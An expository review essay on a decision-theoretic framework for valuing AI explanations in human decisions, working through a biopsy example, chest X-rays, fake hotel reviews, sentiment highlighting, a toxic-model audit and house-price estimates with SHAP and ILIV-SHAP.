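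The heatmap could improve or worsen these doctors' decisions. If it prompts them to look again and recognise the A patterns they had missed, they could reach 0.58, even though the heatmap alone is worth only 0.53. If they order a biopsy whenever it lights up, they will fall to 0.53, below where they started.

The gap between the two values can be large in real data. In a house-price example from the 2025 version of Guo and colleagues' paper, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced the ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the agent already had people's estimates, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points.

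The human-complementary value can underestimate how much people could improve, because R(D) is the score an ideal agent could get from people's decisions, which may be far above what the people themselves score. Doctors who ordered biopsies for all 100 patients would score 0.30. An ideal agent would learn nothing from their decisions, so it would score 0.50 and the human-complementary value would be 0.08. Yet the doctors could gain 0.28, most of it just by abandoning a bad policy. Doctors who ordered biopsies for everyone except the patients with pattern A would score only 0.22, but their human-complementary value would be zero, because an agent could reach the benchmark by reversing every decision. Hullman says only that a small value gives little reason to expect gains from extracting more information. To find people's total possible gain, researchers also need to compare the benchmark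 with people's actual scores.

### The chest X-ray example

Guo and colleagues tried the calculation on chest X-rays and patient records from MIMIC, a large collection of hospital data. They defined disease as cardiac dysfunction, based on two blood tests, and kept the illustrative biopsy rule. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They take this as a sign that explanations could help.

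They then trained a model to predict the disease from the X-rays and produced four types of explanation: LIME scores, SHAP scores, similar patients with the same predicted label, and similar patients with the opposite label. Both kinds of similar-patient example had a higher independent value than LIME or SHAP. All four fell well short of the theoretic value, so even with the most informative one, a physician would have to get much of what she needs from the X-ray itself.

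This order doesn't measure how useful the four would be to her. A display that only reprinted the X-ray would have the highest possible independent value but explain nothing. Guo and colleagues warn that the order may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

### Estimating the benchmark from real data

Many patients share each pattern in the invented example, but real X-rays are all different. If researchers treat each image as its own signal, every signal has exactly one known outcome. The ideal agent then appears to know from the scans alone who is ill, and the benchmark for the 100 patients would rise from 0.58 to 0.65.

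Guo and colleagues address this problem by grouping similar cases. They first cluster the explanations, then use the features to subdivide the cases that share an explanation cluster and a prediction. This order ensures that the features still determine the explanation, as the no-added-value result requires. They estimate the disease rate in each cluster from one part of the data and check the resulting decisions on another. Among the groupings whose score drops by less than 0.01 between the two parts, they choose the one with the highest score overall.

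Clustering discards detail, so people who see the original images could exceed the new benchmark. Guo and colleagues accept this and say that user studies should show participants the clustered signals too. With X-rays, that might mean showing a composite of several patients' images and running the model and the explanation method on the composite. Few physicians would see this as resembling their work. If researchers show them real X-rays instead, the figure of 0.12 is an estimate, not an upper limit, and a physician who reads X-rays well could exceed it.

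The choice of method also affects the estimate. For the same kind of X-ray task, the companion paper *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained prediction models to estimate the probability of disease instead of clustering the images. Scored by the squared rule, the information in the X-rays was worth 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with a linear model and 0.108 with boosted decision trees, so the highest estimate was over 40 percent above the lowest. The paper argues for using the best-calibrated model, here the decision trees, although the neural network was more accurate.

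Physicians may also know things that the dataset leaves out, such as how breathless the patient looked, and then R(X) is not an upper limit either. Guo and colleagues look for such private knowledge in people's decisions, assuming that any information people use will eventually affect what they choose. If an ideal agent does better with both the features and the decisions than with the features alone, the decisions contain information that the features lack.

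In the companion paper, radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of all five AI models tested. That could reflect private knowledge, but the radiologists may also have seen something in the image that the models missed. Clustering creates a similar ambiguity, because decisions can appear to contain private knowledge when they only restore detail lost in clustering. The test can also miss private knowledge. A physician who learns something that raises a patient's risk from 5 to 40 percent will skip the biopsy either way, so her decision won't reveal what she learned.

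### When the scoring rule is uncertain

Researchers can simplify comparisons across scoring rules by using V-shaped rules, each of which has a single threshold probability at which the best action changes. The biopsy rule works the same way apart from its scale, and its threshold equals the score for no biopsy. For a yes-or-no state, any scoring rule is equivalent to a weighted combination of V-shaped rules, so a signal with the higher benchmark at every threshold also has the higher benchmark under every scoring rule.

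For a single task, Guo and colleagues propose reporting the lowest theoretic value across all thresholds from 0 to 1. This minimum is always zero, because at a threshold of 0 the best policy is to biopsy everyone, whatever the scan shows. In the invented example, the scan is worth 0.10 at a threshold of 20 percent, 0.16 at 30 percent, 0.08 at 50 percent and nothing from 70 percent upwards. The minimum becomes informative if researchers consider only thresholds that a hospital might use. Between 20 and 50 percent, the scan is worth at least 0.08 on the biopsy scale.

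The method works better for comparing two signals. The companion paper compared the five X-ray models at thresholds one percentage point apart. VisionTransformer added the most to the radiologists' reports at every threshold, and Inception v3 added the least. A hospital could choose between them without deciding how bad it is to miss a case. However, the differences were slight under the squared rule.

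### The dispute over verifiability

Fok and Weld have a different account of when explanations help. They argue that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. Their main example is a maze. An AI says whether there is a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path may take a long search, but checking one is quick, so people can accept the paths that work and spend their effort on the mazes where the AI went wrong. (The check works in only one direction, since a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.)

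Explanations that describe how the AI reached its answer rarely let a person check whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld accept that a heatmap can expose a serious mistake, for example by highlighting something outside the lung in a scan for lung cancer. But models often make mistakes for plausible reasons and can also be right for bad ones. A physician who correctly distrusts the explanation still has to make the diagnosis herself.

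In the 2025 version of their paper, Guo and colleagues reply that this requirement applies only to uninformed agents, because someone with relevant knowledge can benefit from an explanation that contains no direct information about the state. Guo and colleagues seem to equate verifiability with stating the probability that the AI is right, which isn't what Fok and Weld mean. A person can check a path through a maze but can't check a stated probability, and Fok and Weld treat confidence scores as an alternative that explanations usually fail to outperform.

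The maze path fits Hullman's framework well. It is computed from the maze, so it adds nothing for an ideal agent, but it helps people by making information they already have easier to use. Fok and Weld go too far in cases like the biopsy. Nobody can verify a 70 percent risk before the biopsy, but an explanation that helps a doctor recognise pattern A would still improve her decisions.

Fok and Weld also measure success differently from Hullman. They want the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. Suppose an AI flags exactly the patients with pattern A and so scores 0.58 by itself. An explanation that raises the doctors' score from 0.54 to 0.56 has positive value by Hullman's measure but fails by Fok and Weld's. No explanation could meet their standard here unless the doctors knew something that wasn't in the scan.

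Fok and Weld support their view with a table of 29 tasks from published studies. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but they performed just as well when the AI gave no explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, and the five successes involved mazes and question-answering, where people can often check an answer. The table also doesn't show how much room for improvement each task had, so it may be that no explanation could have worked in some of the failures.

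Fok and Weld's account can be used to predict which explanation methods will help, while the theoretic value can't. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI says which is closest. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting the path to that exit won't help much, because people would still have to find the other two paths to compare them. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help more. Both explanations have the same theoretic value.

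## Testing explanations with people and interpreting the results

The theoretic and human-complementary values describe what an explanation could add, but researchers need an experiment to measure what it actually adds. They show two groups the same cases and model predictions, give one randomly chosen group the explanation too, and score everyone by the same rule. The behavioral value is the average score with the explanation minus the average score without it. Random assignment prevents more skilled participants from sorting themselves into one group. Guo and colleagues add that most studies also need a regression to account for practice and differences between people.

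### Reading a gain against its limits

In the biopsy example, doctors without the explanation ordered biopsies for a random 20 of the 40 patients with pattern A and averaged 0.54 points per patient. Suppose doctors who see the heatmap order biopsies for 30 of those patients and nobody else. On average 21 of the 30 are ill, so the doctors earn 21 points from the biopsies and 35 from the other 70 patients. Their average is 0.56, so the behavioral value of the explanation is the difference, 0.02.

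The explanation's gain of 0.02 was half of what was possible for these doctors, since the human-complementary value was 0.04. It was only a quarter of the theoretic value of 0.08, but the doctors had already gained half of that value by themselves. If the human-complementary value had been 0.20, the same gain would have been a poor result.

A negative value means that people did worse with the explanation, as the doctors would if they ordered a biopsy whenever the heatmap highlighted something. An ideal agent would never do worse, because it can always ignore an extra signal. A loss too large to be due to chance therefore shows that people misused the explanation or let it distract them from the scan, which can happen even when the explanation is informative.

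A gain can also exceed the theoretic value. Nobody who has only the scan can average more than 0.58, so a gain above 0.08 requires a starting score below 0.50, which doctors could get by never ordering a biopsy. Doctors who order one for everybody start at 0.30. If an explanation brings them to 0.54, they gain 0.24, three times the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of poor task design, since telling participants how common the disease is might have helped as much. That is fair if the researchers never told them. But if doctors really do order too many biopsies, their low starting score is a finding, and the next step is to compare the explanation with a one-line reminder of the base rate. (The estimated benchmark may also be too low.)

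### Fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues' 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning applies these comparisons to two earlier experiments. In the first, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked online workers to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers had made up the rest. A simple classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, correctly labeled about 87 percent of the 320 test reviews. Groups of 80 people received different kinds of help, and each person judged 20 reviews.

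| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| Answer and random heatmap | about 69% |
| Answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Answer and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Answer and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

In the reanalysis, the behavioral value is 0.10 for heatmaps (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.13), 0.08 for similar reviews (0.04 to 0.11) and 0.07 for random heatmaps (0.03 to 0.10). These are gains over people who saw only the classifier's answer. When Lai and Tan showed explanations without the answer, accuracy rose only slightly. In their main text, Guo and colleagues attribute the heatmaps to LIME, but Lai and Tan shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier itself. The shading didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

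Guo and colleagues find the gains unsurprising, because people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Their rounded figures imply a theoretic value of about 0.5, so the heatmap achieved a fifth of it. Since guessing scores 0.5, the figures also imply a benchmark close to perfect accuracy, which is well above the classifier's 87 percent and may be too high.

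The random heatmap's effect is harder to explain. It shaded words without regard to how the classifier had used them, yet it produced about two-thirds of the real heatmap's gain. Behavioral value measures every effect of giving people an explanation, including any increase in the machine's credibility. Participants followed the classifier on 73.4 percent of reviews with a random heatmap and 78.7 percent with a real one. Lai and Tan concluded from this difference that the real weights had more than a placebo effect.

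A rough calculation suggests that participants mostly got a further push to follow the classifier. Someone who followed an 87-percent-accurate classifier on a randomly chosen 78.7 percent of reviews would be correct 71 percent of the time. Participants with the real heatmap were correct 72.5 percent of the time. For the random heatmap, the same calculation gives 67 percent, and participants were correct about 69 percent of the time. Neither heatmap seems to have helped people much in noticing the classifier's mistakes. Lai and Tan's own tests lead to a similar conclusion, because participants followed correct answers significantly more often than wrong ones with the random heatmap but not with the real one.

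Compared with the random heatmap, the real one added about 0.03, not 0.10. Researchers who want to attribute a gain to an explanation's content therefore need a control group that sees a meaningless explanation. Guo and colleagues' definition of behavioral value doesn't require this control.

The instructions may also have mattered more than the explanations. Participants who saw only the classifier's answer didn't know how accurate it was, which Hullman and colleagues would count as an incompletely specified problem. Telling participants the accuracy helped at least as much as any explanation, and even falsely telling them it was only 50 percent helped significantly. A participant who accepted every answer would have scored 87 percent, a gain of 25 points.

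### Positive and negative reviews

In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks, including law-school admission questions, on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84 percent of the time. The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted text, chosen by either LIME or one of the researchers. Depending on the group, the highlights always supported only the AI's answer, always supported both possible answers, or supported both only when the AI was unsure and otherwise just the AI's answer. Each group had about 100 people. They earned extra for exceeding 90 percent accuracy, so they couldn't get the full bonus by copying the AI.

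In the reanalysis, all eight behavioral values lie between −0.02 and 0.01. Highlighting the evidence for both answers had the clearest effect, lowering accuracy on beer reviews by 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03). Guo and colleagues report that the explanations added almost no information to people's existing decisions, except for one type of highlight on book reviews. They conclude that their framework would have predicted the failure.

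That conclusion relies on a narrower measure than the human-complementary value, because it gives the ideal agent the participants' decisions and the highlights but not the review. Yet Guo and colleagues argue elsewhere that an explanation can help by drawing out information in the case itself. There was room for such help here, since people who saw the AI's confidence still misjudged 11 percent of the beer reviews, even though Bansal and colleagues had picked unambiguous ones. The calculation shows that the highlights were a poor substitute for reading the review, but it can't rule out that they would help people read it better.

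The averages also combine two opposite effects. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On beer reviews, highlights supporting the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, leaving almost no net change. If explanations also made people accept the AI's answer more often on the hotel reviews, scores would rise, because the classifier was far better than the participants. This would explain both results even if the explanations were equally informative. It also fits Bansal and colleagues' complaint that in earlier studies, including Lai and Tan's, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping.

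A better test of the framework's predictions would compare the calculated potential gain with the actual gain across many tasks. In the companion paper, Guo and colleagues do this for four tasks, using a dataset in which 1,088 people gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's advice. Judging art had both the largest potential gain (0.177 on the squared-error scale) and the largest actual gain (0.058). But a question about cities, which had the smallest potential gain (0.092), produced an actual gain of 0.034, more than twice that of a census task with a potential gain of 0.115. They say that the potential gain predicts the actual gain, but the support is weak because there are only four tasks and the two measures rank them differently. The tasks also involved advice without explanations.

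### The audit for toxic training data

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also test the toxic-comments audit that Hullman uses as an example. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each test prompt, they randomly picked one of the two models to continue the text. The auditor saw the prompt, the continuation and up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, each with a short description. The auditor then said whether the model was toxic, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

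The behavioral value was 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five (0.03 to 0.05). The information the features carried about the training data stopped increasing after the third feature. Guo and colleagues infer that the auditor left much of that information unused, and that training the auditor might help.

The auditor, however, was Qwen3-14B, a language model that also wrote the descriptions of the features. The gains show how a language model uses these descriptions and are not evidence about people. Some of the gain may also come from a difference between the prompts, since only the prompt with features gave Qwen the role of a security analyst. Neither prompt specified how often the toxic model was in use or how answers would be scored, although participants need both, according to Hullman's essay. And with only two models, Qwen could have told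 them apart by an accidental difference that would be useless for auditing a third.

There is also a theoretical problem, though this is an inference from the framework's definitions and not a published finding. Hullman writes that an explanation can at best help people extract information already implicit in a model's inputs and outputs. This follows from the no-added-value result, which assumes that an ideal agent can work out the explanation for itself. The agent can do so in the biopsy example because it knows which model made the prediction. In the audit, the unknown fact is which model is running. An agent with only the prompt and the continuation can't work out the features, because it doesn't know which model's internal activity to examine.

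Suppose both models continue a polite prompt with the same harmless sentence. An auditor who sees only the text will be right half the time. If a feature for insults is active inside the toxic model and inactive in the other, an auditor who sees the features will always be right. The inputs and outputs have a theoretic value of 0, but the explanation has a value of 0.5. The proof requires that the probability of explanation z given input x and output ŷ not depend on the state s, so that p(z | x, ŷ, s) = p(z | x, ŷ), but here it does. The result would still hold if researchers computed the features by running one fixed model on the text, whichever model had written it.

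The published benchmark could hide this problem. Guo and colleagues' procedure starts by clustering the explanations, so its estimate for the inputs includes whatever the explanations reveal. The estimate may still be a reasonable limit for an auditor who sees everything, but it isn't a limit set by the inputs and outputs alone. This dependence on the explanations could make the framework more useful for audits, because different ways of examining a model's internals could have different benchmarks, which researchers could compare before recruiting participants.

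### Explanations that point to what people miss

Researchers can repeat the calculation on decisions that people make with help, to see what they still overlook. In the companion paper, Guo and colleagues did this for an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions captured about 65 percent of the available information, and people's unaided judgements captured about 15 percent. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements captured only about 30 percent.

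The same paper proposes an explanation meant to close such gaps, called ILIV-SHAP (ILIV stands for "instance-level information value"). While SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, ILIV-SHAP divides the improvement in score that an ideal agent that already had people's decisions would get from the prediction.

Suppose a model values a house at $230,000, compared with an average of $200,000, and SHAP attributes $10,000 of the difference to size and $20,000 to the quality of the finish. Suppose such houses do sell for $230,000, and the agent does best by trusting the model over people's guesses. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, the agent's squared error starts at 900. Revealing size first cuts it to 400, and then revealing the finish cuts it to 0. In the other order, it falls to 100 and then to 0. Averaged over the two orders, size reduces the squared error by 300 (the average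 of 500 and 100) and the finish reduces it by 600 (the average of 400 and 800).

This doesn't quite isolate what people miss, because at each step the agent receives the model's partial prediction but not the inputs behind it. Size can therefore be credited with moving the estimate in the right direction even if people had already taken it into account.

To test the method, Guo and colleagues recruited 421 people to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person priced 12 houses alone and then revised the estimates with an AI's help. They saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. One model used all six facts, with noise added to reduce its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were almost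 equal, at 14.3 and 14.5 percent of the price, but the first could improve people's guesses more, by 4.61 percentage points compared with 2.00.

Participants saw no explanation, SHAP scores, or SHAP scores with some inputs highlighted. The highlights marked inputs whose ILIV-SHAP score was worth at least 25 cents of a participant's bonus. The table shows how much average error fell, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

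| Model | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts | 5.96 (5.50–6.42) | 5.88 (5.47–6.28) | 6.94 (6.50–7.38) |
| Four plain facts | 6.33 (5.90–6.76) | 6.22 (5.71–6.72) | 5.31 (4.80–5.83) |

With the six-fact model, adding highlights to SHAP reduced error by 1.06 points more than SHAP alone, a statistically significant improvement. SHAP alone did no better than no explanation. With the four-fact model, the highlights made the result 0.91 points worse. One possible reason is that they indicated the model had significant information to add when it had little.

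The experiment gives less support to the claim that a more complementary model leads to better decisions. Averaged over the three conditions, error fell by 6.24 points with the six-fact model and 5.96 with the four-fact model, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.555). Without highlights, error fell slightly more with the four-fact model. In every condition, error also fell by more than the model could have reduced it for an ideal agent already using people's guesses. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from correcting guesses that were less accurate than the information in them allowed.

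No group saw random highlights, so a placebo effect like the one in the hotel-review experiment is possible. Two results count against it. The highlights hurt when the model had little to add, and with the six-fact model they didn't bring people's final estimates closer to the AI's.

Guo and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because they created the complementarity themselves by disguising two useful facts. They leave the more realistic case, in which the person or the AI has private information, for future work. A doctor who overlooks a shadow on an X-ray can look again if it is highlighted, but these participants could not have learned what "Feature Y" meant from any highlight.
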